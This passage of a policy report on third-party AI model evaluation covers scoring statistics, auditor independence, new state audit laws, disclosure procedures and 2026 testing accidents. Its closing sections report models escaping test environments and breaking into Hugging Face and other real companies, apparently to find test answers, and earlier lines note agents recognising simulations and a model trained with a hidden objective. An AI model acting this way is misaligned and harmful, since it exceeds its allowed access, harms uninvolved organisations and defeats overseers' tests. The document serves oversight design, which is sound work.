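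A pilot on a few tasks comes before the full test, mainly to find broken tasks. The institutes had many. In one, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Across the easier benchmark, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Those faults could have made the second model look less capable than it was. The evaluators should solve every task themselves, repair what they can, freeze a new version and discard the pilot scores.

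### From the transcripts to the report

After the main runs, the evaluators exchange transcripts, the full records of what each model read, wrote and did. They should wait until both have finished, because otherwise one may adjust its method after seeing the other's results. Transcripts show why a model got the score it did. In the cyberattack tests, one model made the same tool call three or more times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, so it was stuck rather than short of time. Transcripts from the fraud tests also showed that some agents had recognised the simulation, a problem Apollo also had with Claude Opus 4.6. If the models are unreleased, the exchange has to stay within the Desk team for that developer.

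Scoring should be blind where possible. Someone removes the names of the model and the evaluator from the transcript, and a second person scores it without seeing the first verdict. In the agent exercise, Singapore kept the judge models' verdicts off the main scoring sheet because participants in the previous round had worried about being influenced by them. Blinding is imperfect because an experienced tester may recognise a model by its style. It also matters less when the result is a fact, such as whether the model reached the database.

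To reconcile their results, the evaluators then go through each task on which the scorers disagreed and decide whether the rule was unclear, somebody made a mistake or the task was broken. If they drop a broken task, they drop it for every model. They shouldn't negotiate a single number. If one evaluator still has 22% and the other 41% after they have corrected the errors, the report should include both figures.

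The report should give the original claim, the excluded tasks, the scores before and after reconciliation, and the details another evaluator would need to repeat the test. Anyone comparing the models will also want to know how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose Model A and Model B each take a test of 200 tasks, and both pass close to 60%. Even if the models are equally capable, their scores will usually differ by a few points through luck. Scores also vary between evaluators. Suppose that, luck aside, different evaluators' scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 5 points.

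Let *p* be the pass rate, *n* the number of tasks and *σ* the standard deviation between evaluators. If a different evaluator tests each model, and task outcomes are independent, the gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 2*σ*²)

With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 200 and *σ* = 0.05, this is 1.96 × √(0.0024 + 0.005), or about 0.17, so the gap must be more than about 17 percentage points. Equally capable models would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20.

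If one evaluator tests both models, its habits raise or lower both scores together and cancel out in the comparison. The second term disappears:

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √0.0024 ≈ 0.10

When the same evaluator tests both models, a gap of about 10 points is enough to be significant. For example, if Model A scores 66% and Model B scores 54%, the 12-point gap is significant if one evaluator tested both, but not if the university tested one and the defence laboratory tested the other.

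More tasks would not solve the problem. With 2,000 tasks for each model, the gap needed to tell two models apart falls to about 3 points if one evaluator tests both, but only to about 14 if each has a different evaluator, because extra tasks reduce random error but not the difference between evaluators. A rule that bars evaluators from working with two rival developers therefore makes comparisons much weaker, even if it protects trade secrets.

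The calculation depends on generous assumptions. An evaluator's habits cancel out only if they affect both models equally, and ARC Prize's results show how much a harness can matter to a particular model. The tasks also may not be independent. If 20 of them rely on the same software flaw, a model that can exploit the flaw may pass all 20, so the gap between the models must be larger to show a real difference. However, because both models attempt the same tasks, an analyst can compare them task by task. This comparison can often detect a smaller difference, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both models.

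The standard deviation of 5 points is also invented. To measure the real one, the lead must have several evaluators test the same model.

### Sending one sample to many laboratories

Medical and chemical laboratories have compared their results on identical samples for decades. In 1947 two American doctors, William Belk and William Sunderman, reported that when they sent identical samples to dozens of hospital laboratories in and around Pennsylvania, they got more unsatisfactory answers than satisfactory ones. Such comparisons, called proficiency testing, are now routine. In the United States, medical laboratories must take part for many common tests, and a laboratory that deliberately sends its test sample to another laboratory for analysis can lose its certificate.

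The organiser prepares one batch of material, such as water with a known amount of nitrate, and checks that every bottle is the same. Each laboratory measures its bottle by its normal method without being told the amount. The organiser then calculates a *z*-score, which is the laboratory's result minus the accepted value, divided by the standard deviation the scheme allows. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory, while one below −3 or above 3 means something went wrong.

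A lead could use a model as the sample. An open-weight model suits this best, because everyone can run an identical copy that no developer will update halfway through. Suppose six evaluators run the 200-task test on it and get scores of 52%, 56%, 58%, 60%, 65% and 69%. The average is 60% and the standard deviation is about 6.2 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Removing its effect leaves √(6.2² − 3.5²), or about 5 points, due to differences between evaluators. This estimate is rough because it comes from only six evaluators.

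The shared model can also correct comparisons that different evaluators have already made. Each evaluator subtracts its score for the shared model from its score for the developer's model, which removes the effect of any scoring habit that affects both equally. If each evaluator runs the shared model through the 200 tasks once, the gap needed to show a real difference falls only from 17 points to about 14, because the extra measurement adds random error. With ten runs each, it falls back to about 10. Two evaluators barred from each other's developers could therefore still produce comparable results with some extra computing time.

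Nobody knows a model's true ability, whereas laboratories testing water can compare their results with the amount of nitrate the organiser added. The average of the evaluators' scores is a bad substitute for the true value, because low scores in a test of dangerous abilities often mean weak elicitation. The evaluator with 69% may therefore be the best of the six. The lead should ask the one with 52% what it did differently, and check that the one with 69% did not count failures as successes.

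The coordinator can get closer to a known answer by using a model deliberately trained to have a flaw and checking whether each evaluator finds it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

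## Deciding who selects, pays and checks the evaluators

A lead coordinator can learn which evaluators are good at finding flaws by planting one in a model. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator, as the signatories of the White House accord do, may not want the best evaluator, because a thorough test is more likely to delay its product.

### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can break into company networks. If the developer renews the evaluator's contract, the evaluator will make $2 million in profit. The developer has a 40% chance of renewing after a blunt report and a 90% chance after a lenient one. A lenient report therefore raises the evaluator's expected profit by 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million.

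If somebody catches the evaluator being lenient, it loses other clients worth $10 million. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the expected cost is $10 million × *p*, so leniency pays whenever *p* is below 10%. If the report is confidential and nobody repeats the test, *p* might be 2%, and the expected cost would be only $200,000.

A lead can make honesty more profitable than leniency by rechecking reports. If it rechecks one in five, and a recheck exposes leniency three times in four, *p* is at least 15%. It could also choose the developer's next evaluator at random. The evaluator would then lose no future work by writing a blunt report, so even a 2% chance of being caught would outweigh the gain from leniency. The evaluator could still save money by running a cheap test, so the fee has to cover a proper one and somebody has to check that it was run.

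These problems can arise even when the evaluator is honest. Max Bazerman and colleagues, who study how people make decisions, argued in 1997 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they try. An evaluator reading an ambiguous transcript may give a familiar client the benefit of the doubt.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator.

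Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

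Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe the trial they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have a private audit. Chance decided which 233 would enter a reformed system and which 240 would stay in the old one. The reform had four parts:

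- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

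Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at factories in the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

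The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

When the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories probably made most of the cuts because the regulator usually threatened to close factories that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but seldom did so to those just over it.

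The average depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good evidence that the high readings were real. Around 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year. The trial also tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but this is weaker evidence because every auditor in that group started receiving it at the same time.

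Gujarat's regulator then adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), which funded some of the research, reports that the regulator's leaders approved random allocation, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and that the changes took effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also dates the requirement for random assignment to 2015. Adoption does not establish that the auditors have stayed honest since, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could fade, for example if the recheckers began to collude with the auditors.

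### What a lead for AI testing could copy

A lead could copy random assignment and central payment fairly easily. It would need a separate list of evaluators for each subject, since a specialist in viruses can't test network attacks. It should also assign evaluators for longer than the trial did. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than one year when an auditor has to learn a complicated client's books, and an embedded evaluator has even more to learn about a developer.

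Rechecking is harder to copy in AI testing. In Gujarat the colleges measured quantities with a legal limit, at the same outlets as the auditors and with the same technology and procedures. Some AI tests are at least as easy to repeat, because a frozen copy of a model does not change from week to week as a factory's waste water does. If one evaluator reports that a model reached the database in 10 of 100 runs, a second evaluator can run the test again with the same tools and settings. Suppose the model then succeeds in 8 of 20 runs. If the true rate were 10%, fewer than one in a thousand sets of 20 runs would give a result that high, so the lead would have good reason to ask for the transcripts.

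But an evaluator also has to decide which tools to build, whom to interview and when to stop looking. If it reports no sign of deception, a second evaluator that repeats the same questions will probably get the same answers, while one that tries a different method may find something an honest, competent evaluator could have missed. Rechecking such a finding can show whether the first evaluator did the work it described, but not whether it should have found more.

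Paying for accuracy is riskier still. If a bonus depended on matching the rechecker's result, evaluators would have a reason to choose the most common method, and they would all share its blind spots. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Similarly, a lead could reward evaluators for finding a flaw planted in a model. This works only if evaluators can't tell the planted models from the real ones, which would be hard to arrange for an evaluator who works inside a developer.

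The pollution results also matter for voluntary schemes, because honest reports changed what factories did mainly where a severe penalty was likely. Without a regulator's backing, a lead coordinator could get much better reports and developers could still release the same models.

### From peer review to public inspection in accounting

American companies that sell shares to the public must have an accounting firm audit their books, and they choose and pay the firm themselves. From the late 1970s until 2002, accounting firms checked one another's work, with each large firm picking another every three years to review its procedures and a sample of its audits. The reviewers had the same kind of conflict of interest as the auditors, since a harsh reviewer might not be asked back and could itself face a harsh review.

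The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for non-audit work. Weeks after the collapse, Andersen announced that its latest peer review, by Deloitte & Touche, had found its quality controls sound.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. It registers the firms that audit listed companies and inspects their work, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for most others. It can also fine a firm or bar it from this work. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection cannot cut the PCAOB's budget.

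Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had favoured making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it. The American reform is therefore a test of what better checking can achieve on its own.

Evidence from financial auditing suggests that inspecting auditors helps. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of US-listed companies, Phillip Lamoreaux compared those open to inspection by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, with those in countries whose governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. He found no such differences before inspections began. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied the gradual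 introduction of inspections inside the United States. They reported in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to unexpected profit figures once a company's auditor became subject to inspection, presumably because they trusted the figures more.

Inspection has not made auditing reliable, however. The PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

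Firms can also cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from a former PCAOB employee KPMG had hired. They used the lists to review those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI lead's list of evaluations to recheck would be just as valuable to an evaluator, and people often move between organisations in such a small field.

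### The new state laws

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American state law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires independent audits.

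Under Illinois's audit requirements, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer and that its fee cannot depend on the result. A developer could follow both rules and still drop a strict auditor the following year, so the auditor would still have the $1 million reason to be lenient from the earlier example.

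Publication is the main check. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report must describe the audit's methods and be signed by the lead auditor, who would have something to lose if it proved wrong. But officials cannot tell from a redacted copy alone whether the developer removed trade secrets or embarrassing findings.

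The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. An Illinois auditor, like the accord's auditors, could therefore approve a developer without testing whether its model was dangerous.

California took a different approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved evaluators called independent verification organisations. An earlier draft would have set up a commission to write the safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a smaller job to the existing Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for approving evaluators and procedures for suspending or ending that approval. Possible grounds for either include conflicts of interest, false statements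 in an audit report and poor cybersecurity.

No developer has to use one of these organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. A developer that uses one may pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law gives developers a modest incentive to use one, because a developer sued over harm from its model can point to an audit that followed the recognised standards. The court must treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive.

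The other California law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit AI controls that state law requires. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not review their own work or take a job with the client during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill also banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets an auditor start negotiating for one as soon as the audit is over. Auditors must disclose in their reports any important gaps in the access they received.

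Registration under AB 1405 is closer to a public list than a licence, since applicants describe their services and methods but take no exam. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's own rules on independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

Illinois will require developers to buy audits but appears to have no approved list of auditors. California will have an approved list but will not require developers to buy audits.

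### Proposals for a federal licence

Congress does not appear to have created a federal licence for AI evaluators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the best-known design for one, which they called a "regulatory market". The government would decide the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain accident, and license private organisations to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed organisation. The government would check the organisations' results and could withdraw their licences.

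Supporters hope that competition among the private organisations would produce better tests than a government could write. But developers would still choose among these organisations, which could therefore compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. The design depends on the government noticing such leniency, which would require many of the skills it had hoped to hire from the private organisations.

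Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, is more modest. It would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, and a committee would recommend criteria for certifying those evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The state regulator |
| Audits of American listed companies | The company | The company | The PCAOB, with review by the SEC |
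| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Apparently nobody, as there is no licence |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer, whatever the result | The Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Left open, so normally the audited company | The same | The same agency, with a separate route for accountants |
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government |

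Only the Gujarat trial took both the choice and the payment away from the company under test.

### The argument over who is qualified

All these arrangements need evaluators whom people trust, but the best-known ones have critics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

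Some evaluators have personal ties to developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. METR has also said it takes no funding from frontier developers, although it does receive computing credits from them. AI companies and safety officials say the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to judge what a model can do.

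An evaluator who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, and one with friends or a spouse at a developer might play it down. Neither the belief nor the relationship proves that a particular report is wrong. In Gujarat, the same firms were more honest once factories stopped hiring them, which suggests that a firm's incentives can matter more than its character. But those incentives were financial, and a flat fee would not change what an evaluator believes about AI. Publishing transcripts and having sceptics recheck a sample would address that worry better.

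Commercial firms want more of this work, and some criticise the current tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and do not measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it stands to gain if the government agrees with him.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) argues for professional assurance firms. She runs Schellman, which sells the kind of accredited AI assessments she recommends. She objects that the White House accord doesn't define auditors' qualifications or independence, and she wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and an independent review of assessors' work.

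Her criticism of the accord is correct regardless of who profits from it, and she accepts that technical evaluators know things about models that assurance professionals do not. The risk is in how a government would write the qualifications. If it required an accounting-style accreditation, Schellman could probably qualify quickly, while a small group of researchers who are very good at breaking models might not. If it required published research on AI safety, the researchers would have the advantage. A practical exam with planted flaws would favour whichever group was better at finding them.

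The White House has mostly let the developers decide who selects, pays and checks the evaluators, as it did with their planned standards body. An official told Curi that the developers have the most expertise. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, said in response to proposals of this sort that companies' goodwill is not enough.

### Choosing evaluators for the Model Testing Desk

Suppose the Model Testing Desk decides to assign and pay the evaluators itself. Its four developers each release two frontier models a year, and a thorough test costs $500,000, so testing all eight models costs $4 million. Rechecking one in five tests at the same price adds $800,000 in an average year, for a total of $4.8 million, or $1.2 million per developer. The developers pay at the start of the year, so none can withhold money after a bad report. If one developer were much smaller than the others,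 the Desk could set contributions by revenue.

The Desk also needs a rule on personal ties that leaves it with enough evaluators. Suppose 18 specialists can lead a test for deception, and 12 of them have each worked at one of six developers, two at each. Excluding everyone who has ever worked at a developer would leave six people, while excluding people only from testing their former employer would leave 16 for each developer. The narrower rule is better, provided that the Desk publishes the ties it still allows.

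A developer might refuse to show an unreleased model to an evaluator it had not chosen. The Desk can't compel access in a voluntary scheme, but it could let each developer reject one evaluator per draw and publish how often each developer did so. If a developer rejected every strict evaluator, reporters could soon ask about its record.

Evaluators would now depend on the Desk for work, so they might write what they thought its staff wanted to hear. Drawing names at random would make it harder for the staff to reward favourites. The national measurement institute, which does not hire the evaluators, could choose which tests to recheck and keep the list secret from the Desk as well.

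## Handling disputes, dangerous findings and accidents during testing

Even evaluators with no reason to be lenient will sometimes disagree about a result, and some will find a danger that cannot wait for the final report. Several tests also went wrong in 2026, and the models broke into the computers of real organisations. A lead coordinator will have no time to invent a procedure when one of these problems arises, so its mandate should already contain one.

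### How European privacy authorities overrule a lead

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has a procedure for disagreements with a lead authority. A company operating in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country where its main European office is. This lead authority investigates the company and drafts the decision.

The lead sends its draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they don't reply, the law treats them as agreeing. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", meaning it must explain what is wrong with the draft and why the mistake would put people's rights at significant risk. If the lead accepts an objection and revises the draft, the others get two more weeks to object, according to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023), on which the national authorities sit.

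If the lead rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the board. The board has one month, or two in a complex case, to settle it by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to settle it by a simple majority. The lead still issues the final decision, within a month, but must follow the board's ruling.

### The WhatsApp fine of 2021

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for WhatsApp because WhatsApp's owner, then called Facebook, has its European headquarters there. In December 2018 the DPC began investigating whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and eight of them objected. The DPC revised its draft but could not persuade them, and it referred the dispute to the board on 3 June 2021, according to the law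 firm Erdem & Erdem.

In its *Binding decision 1/2021*, adopted on 28 July 2021, the EDPB found further breaches and told the DPC to consider the turnover of the whole Facebook group when setting the fine. According to the DPC's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the board clearly instructed it to increase the fine, and the DPC settled on €225 million, up from the €30 million to €50 million it had first proposed. WhatsApp itself had expected to pay more than the draft proposed, since it had set aside €77.5 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in line for fine as data watchdogs resolve dispute*.

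Critics also accused the DPC of being slow. Foo (2021), in *WhatsApp privacy case must be decided in a month, says EU watchdog*, called the decision "long-delayed", and BNN Bloomberg counted at least 28 open Irish investigations of technology companies. In the WhatsApp case, the DPC took about 24 months to produce its first draft, while the objections, the board's ruling and the final decision took about eight. The GDPR set deadlines for nearly every step except producing that draft. To address this, an EU regulation adopted in 2025 will normally give a lead 15 months to produce a draft, starting in April 2027.

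The DPC later challenged the board's power to make it widen an investigation and write a new draft, but lost in the General Court in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025). Without that power, a lead could keep an issue from the board by never investigating it.

### A faster version for AI testing

The European deadlines are much too long for AI testing, because the first four-week period for objections would use up nearly all of a 30-day access period. A lead coordinator could keep the same steps but shorten the deadlines.

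Suppose the Model Testing Desk had decided that the model with scores of 22% and 41% was under the 30% threshold. The defence laboratory could object within the three days the mandate allows for comments. It would have to explain why its higher score was the better guide and warn that the developer would otherwise release the model without extra safeguards. If the Desk rejected the objection, a panel would have five working days to rule. The panel could be made up of one person from the measurement institute and two evaluators who had no part in the test. It would decide what the result meant, but both scores would stay in the report.

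The Desk's consultations take at least seven of the 21 working days, so a five-day appeal would leave at most nine for testing. The Desk also needs a deadline for its own draft to avoid repeating the Irish problem. If it misses that deadline, any evaluator should be able to go straight to the panel.

The American and British institutes could not use this procedure to settle a disagreement with each other. European privacy authorities apply the same law, and a common board can bind them all, but nobody has that authority over two national governments. The institutes could still agree to each publish their reasons.

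### What a coordinator does when many vendors share a flaw

A dispute can wait a week, but an evaluator who discovers that a model can help someone make a biological weapon must decide that day whom to tell. Software security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details.

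If many vendors use the same faulty component, a coordinator can organise the response. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It identifies the products that contain the component, warns their vendors in confidence, proposes a common publication date and writes a public notice. It cannot order vendors to fix their products. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, defines the coordinator as an "optional participant".

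A coordinator is almost certain to treat somebody unfairly. According to CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, it will either miss a vendor or make vendors that have finished a fix wait for the rest. CERT/CC therefore normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not every vendor is ready.

Secrets shared among many companies also tend to leak. In June 2017, researchers at Google privately warned chip makers about flaws in their processors, including the one later called Spectre. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but press reports forced them to do so six days early. Intel had not told the American government's cyber response team, which learned of the flaws when the public did. A lead for AI testing should therefore tell the government well before it tells the wider group of companies.

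Dangerous AI findings are also harder to publish safely than software flaws. A vendor can often patch a flaw, after which publishing the details does little harm. But a developer may be unable to remove a model's knowledge of biology, and a description of how the model helped make a weapon would stay dangerous for years. The public notice should therefore describe the kind and severity of the danger, but not the method.

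Finding everyone affected by a weakness is harder with AI models than with ordinary software. A software vendor can check a list of components, but an AI developer has to test its own model to learn whether it shares the weakness. The lead coordinator's warning to other developers should therefore include a safe way to test for it.

### Whom to tell about a dangerous finding

The evaluator should repeat the test once, in case of a scoring error, and then tell the developer and the lead on the same day. It makes sense to tell the developer first because it can restrict access to the model immediately. The lead should also hear directly from the evaluator, because otherwise the developer could decide how alarming the result sounded.

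The lead should report a dangerous finding to the government within 24 hours, through one office. It should then tell the other developers within five working days, because they may have the same weakness and will need several days to test for it. That deadline gives the lead time to remove the first developer's name and any commercial details.

The deadline for telling the public about a weakness depends on whether customers already have the model. If the model is unreleased, nobody outside the scheme is exposed yet, so the notice can come out on the release date. If it is on sale, a 90-day deadline would give the developer time to add safeguards, and the lead could publish earlier if it found someone exploiting the weakness.

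The lead also needs the right to request a pause. An evaluator can stop its own test, but only the developer can stop training the model or postpone its release. Suppose the lead can request a delay of up to ten working days, and the developer has one working day to answer in writing. During the delay, a second evaluator tries to reproduce the finding. If it can't, the pause ends early, which shortens the delay from a false alarm. If the developer refuses the request, its answer goes into the public notice. In a country with a regulator that can enforce a pause, the lead can also pass the request to the regulator.

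### Hugging Face and the missed warnings

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment while OpenAI staff were measuring how well they could hack. The models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July the responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. The responders took the server offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

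Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. It reported the intrusion to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public the following day.

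In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is accurate for the 19 July alert, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its systems. If OpenAI had been required to report the June alert to a lead coordinator, someone outside the company could have asked why the test was still running.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only what happened between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the June decision to let the test continue. After an accident, the investigators should therefore choose the period they examine.

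### One contractor and four developers

The other accidents happened during tests by outside evaluators. Most involved Irregular, an Israeli company with about 45 employees that tests models for several rival developers, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Irregular's test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left one open. Some models then attacked real companies, in several cases because a fictional target had the same name as a real business.

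Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it informed Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

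| Developer | Who ran the test | Who found the problem | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Anthropic, in old test records | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | Irregular | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular | Irregular | Late July | 18 September |
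| OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Security Institute | The institute's security monitoring | 3 August, for OpenAI | 4 August |

Meta confirmed that it learned of its incident from Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. An Irregular spokesperson called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*).

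Google took much longer than the others to tell the public. Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google told the affected companies and the federal authorities but made no announcement until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google argued that it did not need to disclose the incident because the model did no damage and stopped once it identified the companies as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws, but these three companies had not invited anyone to look.

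On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said it had already told every affected developer by then, so it presumably knew about Google. Irregular had its own reasons to stay quiet, since a contractor owes its clients confidentiality and may lose them if it talks. A lead coordinator with a duty to publish could have answered the question.

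The British institute's accident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and some of them acted against real people. The institute's security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. But the institute did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). It may have needed the time to work out which model had done what, since only two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's models.

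### Whether a lead would have caught the mistake

The shared contractor spread one mistake across four developers. Suppose any contractor has a 5% chance of accidentally leaving a test environment connected. If the developers use four separate contractors, there is about a 19% chance that at least one developer is affected, but less than one chance in 100,000 that all four are. If they share one, both chances are 5%. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 either way, so sharing a contractor makes an accident less likely, but any accident affects all four developers.

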